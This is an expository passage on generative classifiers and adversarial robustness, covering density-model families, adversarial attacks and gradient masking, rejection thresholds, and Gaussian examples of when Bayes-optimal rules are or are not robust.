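# Adversarial robustness and anomaly detection in generative classifiers and likelihood-based models

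## Generative classifiers, adversarial examples and density models

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$, and nothing about how the inputs vary. A generative classifier learns how likely an input is under each class, $p(x\mid y)$, and picks the class under which the input is most likely.

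The difference matters because discriminative neural networks are known to misclassify images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Modeling the inputs seems like a remedy. A network that only separates cats from dogs may rely on any faint pattern that distinguishes them, whereas a model of cats has to account for the whole image. It should also assign a low likelihood to inputs unlike the training data, so that a system could decline to classify them.

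Whether this works in practice is disputed. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, found that classifiers built on deep generative models withstood many attacks of the time better than discriminative ones, but declined to claim that they would withstand all possible attacks. Li, Kumar and Pathak report in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) that generative classifiers beat discriminative ones on all five of their datasets, where inputs differed from the training data for ordinary reasons. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports that, of three kinds of generative image classifier, only the one based on a diffusion model did unusually well on sketches, which suggests that the advantage comes more from the training method than from the generative approach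 as such. Results on text are also mixed. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, deleted random tokens (words or pieces of words) until each classifier lost a tenth of its score. Among their largest models, this took deleting 51.1% of the tokens for the discriminative model, 54.4% for a generative diffusion model, and only 37.8% for a generative autoregressive model.

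### Two ways to learn a label

A generative classifier models the joint distribution of inputs and labels as $p(x,y)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. The prior $p(y)$ is the frequency of each class, which one can estimate by counting. The harder part is $p(x\mid y)$, the class-conditional likelihood. Bayes' rule then turns the two into a prediction:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}=\frac{\exp\big(\log p(x,y)\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(\log p(x,c)\big)}.$$

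The right-hand side is a softmax, which ordinary neural classifiers use as their last step to turn a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities. In a generative classifier, each logit is the log joint density $\log p(x,y)$.

This gives the logits a meaning that discriminative logits lack. Adding the same number to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged, so training on labels alone doesn't determine the overall level of a discriminative network's logits. In a generative classifier the level is fixed, and the denominator above is $p(x)$, the density of the input under all classes together. The differences between the logits therefore classify the input, and their overall level indicates whether the input is plausible under the model. Li and colleagues' detectors use the same logits to choose a label and to decide whether to reject the input, so they need no second model.

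Learning $p(x\mid y)$ is more work than classification requires. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", and for years most practitioners agreed. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested this advice by comparing naive Bayes, a generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Both learn a linear boundary between two classes. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear boundary, while naive Bayes converges to the one its assumptions imply.

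With limited data, naive Bayes can outperform logistic regression. For inputs with $n$ features, logistic regression needs on the order of $n$ training examples to come near its best error, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of $\log n$ to come near its own. This is because naive Bayes estimates each of its roughly $2n$ parameters separately, as a simple average, and the chance that any one average is far off shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The faster rate holds only if small errors in the parameters rarely change a prediction, as when most features carry information about the class and are independent given the class. Ng and Jordan's results on 15 datasets largely matched the theory. The few exceptions were mainly small datasets on which logistic regression never caught up.

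The result holds only partly in larger models. Kasa and colleagues, who note that Xue and Titterington had already challenged it in 2008, trained transformers of three sizes on nine text datasets. In one-layer models, the generative advantage on small samples disappeared. At six layers, a generative diffusion model led on small samples and the discriminative model overtook it as data grew, much as in the 2001 result. At twelve layers, generative models again led on small samples, but a masked language model did best on large ones. This model is a hybrid that learns to fill in missing words, including the label. All of these comparisons measure accuracy without an attacker, so they do not test adversarial robustness.

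### Families of density model

A generative classifier's capabilities depend on how it represents $p(x\mid y)$. Some model families compute it exactly, while others only bound it.

Naive Bayes treats the features of an input as independent given the class, so $\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_d \log p(x_d\mid y)$. The parameters are smoothed counts for binary features and usually Gaussian means and variances for continuous ones. The independence assumption fits images poorly because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

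A Gaussian mixture model writes the density as a weighted sum of Gaussian components,

$$p(x\mid y)=\sum_k \pi_{yk}\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_{yk},\Sigma_{yk}),$$

and computes it exactly. With a single component, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half of $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. The square root of that expression is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $x$ lies from the mean in units of the covariance.

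Variational autoencoders (VAEs) assume that a short hidden code $z$ generates each input. The exact likelihood would require a sum over all possible codes, so a second network, $q(z\mid x,y)$, proposes plausible ones and yields the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(x\mid z,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\big).$$

The first term of the ELBO rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises codes that are improbable under the prior. Because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, a classifier that compares ELBOs can err if the bound is looser for one class than for another. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) train one VAE per class and search for the best code by gradient descent at test time. Li and colleagues instead average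 over several sampled codes.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps inputs to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact likelihood,

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p_Z\big(f(x;y)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x;y)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term corrects for stretching by $f$. If $f$ doubles all distances along a line, the density in the original units is twice the density at the mapped point. Likelihoods of continuous data therefore depend on the units, which is one reason for caution in treating them as a measure of plausibility.

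Autoregressive models split the input into a sequence and predict each element from those before it, so that $\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},y)$. This likelihood is also exact. To classify a text, Kasa and colleagues put each candidate label in front of it and run the model once per label. Placing the label at the end would need only one run, but the model would then no longer estimate $p(x\mid y)$.

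An energy-based model assigns every pair of input and label an unrestricted score, the energy, and sets $p(x,y)=\exp(-E(x,y))/Z$. The constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one and is usually impossible to compute. Classification does not require $Z$, because it cancels in Bayes' rule. Rejecting inputs below a density threshold does not require it either, because $Z$ shifts every input's log density equally. Training is difficult because $Z$ changes with the parameters.

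Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image at a random strength $t$, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ tries to predict that noise from the result, $x_t$. The prediction error gives an ELBO, up to a constant $C$ that does not depend on the class:

$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\;-\,\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2\Big]+C,$$

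where $w_t$ weights the noise levels. A diffusion classifier runs the denoiser under each candidate class and chooses the class with the smallest error. As Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, point out, the cost grows with the number of classes, which makes a full evaluation on a dataset such as ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, hard to carry out.

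### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they changed a network's prediction at will by altering a test image imperceptibly. They also found that images made to fool one network often fool another with a different architecture or training data.

Under the usual formal definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an adversarial example is any misclassified input $x'$ whose distance from a natural input $x$ is at most a small budget $\varepsilon$. The definition assumes that so small a change does not alter the true class. Most of the literature uses one of three distances, defined in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance,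 and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

These distances rank perturbations differently. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common $L_\infty$ budget, moves the image an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. Switching one value from 0 to 1 moves it only 1.0 in $L_2$ but uses up the entire range in $L_\infty$. A defence against one kind of change may therefore fail against another. Schott and colleagues found that the leading defence for handwritten digits, which was trained against $L_\infty$ changes, could be fooled by $L_2$ and $L_0$ changes as small as those that fool an undefended network.

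*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the number of input dimensions. If every feature in a linear score $w^\top x$ moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $n$ is the number of features. The increase therefore grows with $n$ even though no feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions tend to cancel. Deep networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them, with the gradient of the loss in place of $w$. This is called the fast gradient sign method. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, it caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its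 wrong answers.

Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), repeat the step. PGD starts at or near $x$, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, and projects the result back into the permitted region. It repeats the step and projection for tens or thousands of rounds. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits on changing the input. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker has less access, perhaps only to the predicted probabilities or labels, but can estimate gradients from repeated queries or build a substitute network and transfer adversarial examples from it. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to assume that the attacker fully knows the defence, following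 the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on a secret algorithm. The defence may still hide fresh random choices made at test time, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

### Why defences look stronger than they are

An attack written for earlier models may fail on a new one for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded on every image. Attacks designed with knowledge of a particular defence are called adaptive, and they have often overturned published results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, reading each paper for possible weak points and then designing an attack to exploit them.

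The most common cause of false confidence is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients a poor guide for attacks without removing the model's errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partially. Some of the defences contained steps with no usable derivative, so they substituted a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For defences that drew random numbers at test time, they averaged the gradient over many draws. For those with long chains of computation, whose gradients vanish or explode, they used a change of variables.

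Generative classifiers are especially prone to this problem. A VAE classifier may sample random codes or run an optimisation loop for each class, and a diffusion classifier averages over random noise, so an attack can easily fail even when the classifier is not robust. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation loops at test time, because adaptive attacks frequently break them and a sound evaluation takes more computation. The ranking therefore omits many generative classifiers.

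Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget does not raise an attack's success rate, and an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so passing these checks does not show that a defence is free of masking.

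Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. It replaces the ordinary training loss with the loss on the worst input the attacker could reach:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

In practice, PGD finds an approximate worst case for each training image, the network learns from the altered image, and the two steps repeat. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in the best-known version of this training, which kept 47% accuracy on small colour images at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. It protects less well against perturbations measured by other distances. According to Huang and colleagues, the strongest current methods add many synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training data, so density models already contribute to robustness without classifying images themselves. A generative classifier has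 to be compared with these networks because undefended ones are easy to beat.

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attacks tried, is only an upper bound on true robustness, since an untried attack might lower it. A lower bound requires a proof, which for some models can show that no change to an input below a given size, the certified radius, alters the prediction. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves robustness within the perturbation budget, and accuracy under attack can never fall below it. If 600 of 1,000 images are classified correctly under every attack tried and a verifier certifies 450 of them, true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, and the other 150 of the 600 may or may not be robust.

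### Rejecting an input

A classifier that can refuse to answer needs a score and a threshold. The natural score for a density model is $-\log p(x)$, which is high for improbable inputs. Li and colleagues set the threshold at the average score on the training data plus a chosen number of standard deviations. They also test a separate threshold for each class, rejecting $x$ if its joint density with the predicted label is too low. This might catch an image of a cat that an attacker has disguised as a dog, if the image is plausible in general but implausible as a dog.

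A stricter threshold catches more anomalies but also rejects more normal inputs. The share of normal inputs rejected is the false positive rate. Researchers often fix this rate, commonly at 5%, and then report the share of anomalies caught. When anomalies are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If ten of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, a 5% rate means about 500 false alarms.

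The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 3 and two anomalies score 2.5 and 4, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal data, which sometimes happens with likelihood-based scores.

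Such tests use two kinds of anomalies. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to an animal classifier, and are not selected to evade the detector. Adversarial examples may be designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier, so a detection rate measured on attacks that target only the classifier will tend to overstate the detector's robustness.

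### A worked example

Consider a single measurement $x$ and two equally common classes. Class A follows a Gaussian with mean −2 and class B a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Each logit is then $\log p(x,y)=-1.61-\tfrac12(x-\mu_y)^2$, where −1.61 collects the log prior and the Gaussian's constant. Subtracting one logit from the other leaves $4x$, so the posterior is

$$p(B\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}.$$

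| $x$ | Logit for A | Logit for B | $p(B\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.61 | −3.61 | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | −4.74 | −2.74 | 0.88 | 0.074 |
| 2 | −9.61 | −1.61 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −73.61 | −33.61 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At $x=2$, the centre of class B, the classifier is confident with good reason. At $x=10$, the input is eight standard deviations from the nearer class, and its density is lower by a factor of roughly 80 trillion. Yet the posterior is even closer to certainty, because Bayes' rule only compares the classes with each other, and B explains $x=10$ far better than A does, even though it explains it poorly.

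A logistic regression with weight 4 and no intercept produces the same posterior at every $x$. Both classifiers therefore have their decision boundary at zero, and an attacker who starts from $x=2$ has to move the input the same distance to cross it. The generative model's only advantage here is that it also provides $p(x)$. Rejecting every input with $\log p(x)$ below −2.97 excludes about 5% of normal data, all of it beyond roughly ±3.65, and easily catches $x=10$. The same rule accepts $x=0$, where both classes are equally likely, because inputs between the classes are not especially rare.

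Schott and colleagues make the posterior itself less confident on unlikely inputs by adding a small constant to each class's likelihood before normalising. When every likelihood is tiny, the constants dominate and the class probabilities become nearly equal. With a constant of 0.001 in this example, $p(B\mid x)$ is still 0.995 at $x=2$ but drops to 0.50 at $x=10$.

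## Theory: when a density model should be robust and when it need not be

With only one feature, a generative classifier and a logistic regression can share a decision boundary, in which case an attacker must change an input by the same amount to fool either. With two or more features, many boundaries separate the training data almost equally well, but some run much closer to the data than others. The theoretical case for generative classifiers is that modelling the inputs favours boundaries farther from the data. This is provably true under some conditions, but under others even a classifier that uses the true distribution is easy to fool.

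### Why modelling the inputs might help

A classifier trained only on labels can ignore much of its input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Adversarial Spheres* that, on a synthetic task with 2,000 input dimensions, a classifier could use only 38% of them and still misclassify only about one in $10^{14}$ inputs. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) reach sceptical conclusions in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, but they allow that a class-conditional density may be harder to fool because it cannot discard any information in the input.

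An example with two features shows the mechanism. Let two equally common classes have means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the first feature and 0.01 on the second. The data form two thin horizontal strips, and the second feature carries no information about the class. Suppose a linear rule predicts the class from the sign of $x_1+20x_2$. For inputs from the class at $(1,0)$, this score has mean 1 and variance $0.2^2+20^2\times0.01^2=0.08$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.08})=99.98\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The rule might well make no errors on a test set of a few thousand inputs. Yet the class mean is only $1/\sqrt{1^2+20^2}\approx0.05$ from the boundary, and a shift of that size toward the boundary flips the label.

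A generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class has weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)=(50,0)$, so its boundary is the vertical line $x_1=0$. An attacker starting at a class mean must move the input by 1 to reach it, twenty times as far. The second feature has the same narrow distribution in both classes, so moving it lowers both class scores equally and leaves their difference unchanged.

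Discriminative training can fail in this example, but it does not have to. With enough data, logistic regression would also find the direction $(1,0)$, which gives the best linear boundary. But on a finite sample, that boundary's accuracy of 99.99997% is hard to distinguish from the other rule's 99.98%, so labels alone give little reason to prefer either rule, whereas fitting the density selects $(1,0)$ directly.

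A related argument concerns how fast the class scores can change. Li and colleagues note that a class likelihood is closely related to the distance between the input and the data of that class. Suppose a classifier picks the class at the smallest distance. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation $\delta$ changes every distance by at most $\|\delta\|$. If the nearest class is at distance $a$ and the next nearest at distance $b$, no perturbation shorter than $(b-a)/2$ can change the prediction. A certified radius for a trained model rests on a bound of this general kind. The logits of an ordinary network have no comparable limit and can change steeply over a short distance. The argument requires distance to be measured in the same units for every class, which is not the case for Gaussians with different covariances.

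The remaining argument is about detection. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and researchers often picture them as lying near a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. The off-manifold conjecture is that adversarial examples lie far from this manifold. It holds in the two-feature example, where the shift of 0.05 is five standard deviations along the second feature and lowers the density by a factor of about 250,000.

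Several earlier defences relied on the conjecture and placed a separate generative model in front of a discriminative classifier to clean up or reject suspicious inputs. Li and colleagues object that the two models may use very different features, so an attacker can find inputs that the generative model scores as normal but the classifier gets wrong. A generative classifier avoids this mismatch. If its density is accurate, an input passes the test only when it lies near the manifold of its predicted class, and the prediction should then be right unless the input is ambiguous. Li and colleagues add a separate check for ambiguous inputs, which compares the predicted probabilities with those typical of the class.

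### A correct density is not enough

A second Gaussian example shows that even a perfect density model can be fragile, although the discussion above suggests that a better density model makes the classifier more robust.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and let $x$ have 100 features with means $y\mu$ and independent noise of standard deviation 1. The first feature has a mean of 2 and the other 99 have a mean of 0.2. For a linear rule that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, the quantity $y\,w^\top x$ is positive whenever the prediction is right. It follows a Gaussian with mean $w^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. Against a linear score, the fast gradient sign method is the strongest $L_\infty$ attack, and with a budget of $\varepsilon$ it lowers this quantity by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The robust accuracy is therefore

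$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the clean accuracy. For an $L_2$ budget, $\|w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_1$.

The Bayes-optimal rule, which compares the two true densities, has weights $w=\mu$. Since $\|\mu\|_2^2=4+99\times0.04=7.96$, we have $\|\mu\|_2=2.82$, and $\|\mu\|_1=2+99\times0.2=21.8$. The rule's clean accuracy is $\Phi(2.82)=99.8\%$, and its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.3$ is $\Phi\big((7.96-6.54)/2.82\big)=\Phi(0.50)$, or 69%. A cruder rule that uses only the first feature has a clean accuracy of $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$ and a robust accuracy of $\Phi(1.7)=95.5\%$.

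| Rule | Clean | $L_\infty$ budget 0.3 | $L_2$ budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, all 100 features | 99.8% | 69% | 96.6% |
| First feature only | 97.7% | 95.5% | 84.1% |

The weak features cause the collapse. Each adds $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ to the mean score, but the attacker can subtract $0.3\times0.2=0.06$ through it, so under attack it is a net loss even though it is real evidence about the class. With 170 weak features instead of 99, clean accuracy would rise to 99.95% and robust accuracy would drop to 50%. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves a general version of this result, in which the Bayes-optimal rule's error under attack approaches one half while a rule restricted to a suitable subspace stays accurate.

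In this example, no classifier, generative or not, can beat the crude rule's 95.5% robust accuracy at this budget. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the best $L_\infty$-robust rule for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\varepsilon z^*)$, where $\varepsilon z^*$ is the shift within the budget that brings the classes closest together. With unit noise, this shift reduces the first mean by 0.3 and cancels the weak ones, so the best rule uses only the first feature.

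The ranking reverses if the attacker's limit is Euclidean, as the last column of the table shows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) proves that the Bayes-optimal rule is also the most robust to $L_2$ perturbations when the classes are equally common and have equal spherical noise, assuming that the most robust rule has a continuous boundary. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) extends results of this kind to other covariances, provided the difference between the class means lies along the directions of smallest variance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes vulnerability in Gaussian models to a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the norm that limits the attacker. A likelihood accounts for the data's geometry but not the attacker's norm.

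With a single feature, there are no weak signals to add up, and the conflict between accuracy and robustness is usually milder. In the one-dimensional examples of *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the boundary that is optimal under attack is often close to the ordinary Bayes boundary.

Whether the Bayes-optimal rule is vulnerable here depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Most of the literature counts any change of prediction after a small enough shift, because an attacker who alters an email or a photograph does not change where it came from. By that definition the optimal rule is vulnerable, since a shift of 0.3 per feature is well below the noise. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier's answer there differs from the true label. An input that crosses the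 optimal rule's boundary has moved to a place where the other class is more probable, so under this narrower definition a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples when the data fill the whole input space. It can have them only where data never occur.

### When the optimal rule is robust

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) found that the optimal classifier's robustness to small Euclidean changes depends on how the covariances of the classes compare.

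The simplest case has two spherical Gaussians with the same variance, whose means are a distance $d$ apart. If the noise is small compared with $d$, almost every input lies close to its class mean, so no perturbation shorter than about $d/2$ will change its label. A richer model, used for images, is a mixture of factor analysers. Each component is a Gaussian with covariance $AA^\top+\sigma^2I$, which is a flat low-dimensional patch plus noise, and many patches together can follow a curved manifold. If all components have the same $\sigma$ and all the matrices $A$ have the same singular values, the optimal rule reduces to choosing the class of the nearest patch as $\sigma$ shrinks. By the triangle inequality, almost every input then keeps its label under any perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between patches of different classes.

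Unequal covariances remove this protection. If one class has almost no variance in some direction while the other varies in every direction, almost every input of the narrow class lies very close to the optimal boundary. Changing one number in the two-feature example is enough to see it. Let the class at $(-1,0)$ have a standard deviation of 0.2 along the second feature, where it had 0.01. For an input at $(1,t)$, the log-odds in favour of its own class are now

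$$50+\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01}-\frac{t^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.01^2}-\frac{1}{0.2^2}\right)\approx 53-4988\,t^2,$$

which reach zero at $t\approx0.10$. That shift is ten standard deviations for the narrow class and half of one for the wide class. The distance to the boundary has fallen from 1 to about a tenth of that, and the classifier still uses both densities exactly. If the narrow class had a standard deviation of 0.001, a shift of about 0.01 would do.

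Richardson and Weiss prove a similar result for discrete features. If nearly all inputs of one class share a single value of some feature, and the other class gives every combination of feature values nonzero probability, then changing that feature by one step changes the classification of almost any input of the first class. They conclude that a classifier based on the true generative model can be arbitrarily vulnerable.

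Its density estimate may still be useful. At $t=0.10$ the total density $p(x)$ has dropped by more than 50 nats (units of natural-log probability), so a threshold would easily reject the input even though the classifier mislabels it. Richardson and Weiss did not study detection, although they note that all adversarial examples in their setting lie off the manifold.

Their conditions don't depend on the number of dimensions. An optimal classifier can be fragile with only two dimensions, while one of their robust examples has 49,152. In that example, each class consists of noisy copies of one face, and fooling the optimal classifier requires visible changes to the picture.

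To see how trained networks behave in such cases, Richardson and Weiss built 15 two-class datasets, 12 from photographs of faces and three from handwritten digits. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class and then drew training and test images from the fitted models, so they knew the optimal classifier exactly. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every dataset. They made a symmetric version, in which all components had the same small noise, and an asymmetric one, in which each class also had one much noisier component.

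For telling male from female faces, fooling the optimal classifier took an average $L_2$ change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric version. When the researchers inspected the face images, they found changes below 1.5 almost impossible to see and changes around 3 obvious. They then trained a convolutional neural network, the standard image classifier of the time, on each of the 15 symmetric datasets. It reached high accuracy every time but was always vulnerable to small perturbations. For smiling versus unsmiling faces, the average change needed was as follows:

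| Classifier | Average $L_2$ change to fool it |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine, radial (RBF) kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.58 |

Wider networks, deeper networks and networks trained on up to a million examples did no better. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of the settings they tried, and it reduced accuracy considerably. They attribute the networks' fragility to the learning method, because a robust and accurate rule existed for each dataset and a kernel machine came fairly close to it with the same data.

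A large average in the table may only mean that the attack searched badly, so some of the numbers are less reliable than others. The theorem on symmetric mixtures supports the large value for the optimal classifier. The radial-kernel machine has no such support, and gradient masking could inflate its score because its gradients fade quickly away from the training points. The kernel machine was also about 7% less accurate than the network on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

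The experiment compares learned discriminative classifiers with a density that is known rather than learned. It shows that discriminative training can miss a robust rule even when one exists. It does not test whether a generative model trained on the same images would find that rule, and small errors in the density matter a great deal.

### Small error rates in many dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues studied classifiers that make a few errors on high-dimensional data. Their inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. A threshold on the input's length separates the classes perfectly.

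A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on another 20 million. The attack was a version of PGD that kept each input on its own sphere, so the true class never changed and the altered input was as probable as the original. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest error this attack found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold, so they are a direct counterexample to the off-manifold conjecture.

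Their explanation is geometric. Let $p$ be the accuracy on the inner sphere and $n$ the dimension. They prove that for any classifier the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}.$$

A cap around one pole is the set of errors that is farthest, on average, from other points. But in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area has to extend almost to the equator. With $n=500$ and 1% errors, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million.

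The bound does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution from unlimited data. When they limited the training set to a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires, although its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the spheres and points out that nearest-neighbour classification fails there. A random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from another point on that sphere but only about 1.64 from a point on the inner one, so its closest training example usually belongs to the wrong class. For the distance argument, this means that distance to a class is a good score only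 if the model has learned the shape of the class, since distances to stored examples can mislead.

Real images probably do not behave like the spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the data and was an average distance of 6.59 from the data. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a far more robust classifier with about the same number of errors. Unlike a sphere, which is the same in all directions, digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also concludes that the bound alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

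### A near-perfect model with confident errors

Fetaya and colleagues raise a different objection to the spheres argument. The argument shows that altered inputs can be as probable as ordinary ones under the true distribution, but a detector uses the model's density. If a mistaken model lowers the score of the correct class without raising the score of any other, the total density falls and the detector rejects the input. The two spheres also do not overlap, so a model that gives the wrong class any density on a sphere is infinitely far from the truth by one of the usual measures. The spheres argument therefore does not settle whether an accurate density model could misclassify an altered input without the detector rejecting it.

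They settled the question with a counterexample. Write $U(a,b)$ for the uniform distribution over points whose distance from the origin is between $a$ and $b$. The two classes are equally common, with true densities

$$p(x\mid0)=\lambda_1U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_1)U(1,1+\Delta),$$
$$p(x\mid1)=\lambda_2U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_2)U(2,3).$$

Nearly all of class 0 is in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 is much farther out. Both classes occasionally produce an input inside the ball, but class 0 does so far more often. The model $q$ matches the true distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it uses a single uniform distribution, $U(0,1+\Delta)$, over both the ball and the shell.

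In 1,000 dimensions, with a shell of width $\Delta=0.05$, $\lambda_1=0.001$ and $\lambda_2=10^{-8}$, enlarging the ball's radius by 5% multiplies its volume by $1.05^{1000}\approx1.5\times10^{21}$. The model spreads class 0 evenly over the enlarged ball, so it puts only about one part in $1.5\times10^{21}$ of the class inside the unit ball, where the true share is one in 1,000.

| Region | Share of class 0 | True $p(0\mid x)$ | Model's $q(0\mid x)$ |
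|---|---|---|---|
| Unit ball | 0.1% | 0.99999 | $6.5\times10^{-14}$ |
| Shell from 1 to 1.05 | 99.9% | 1 | 1 |

Inside the ball, the true odds are 100,000 to 1 in favour of class 0. But the model assigns class 1 a probability of almost 1, because even the tiny share of class 1 in the ball is far larger than the model's estimate for class 0.

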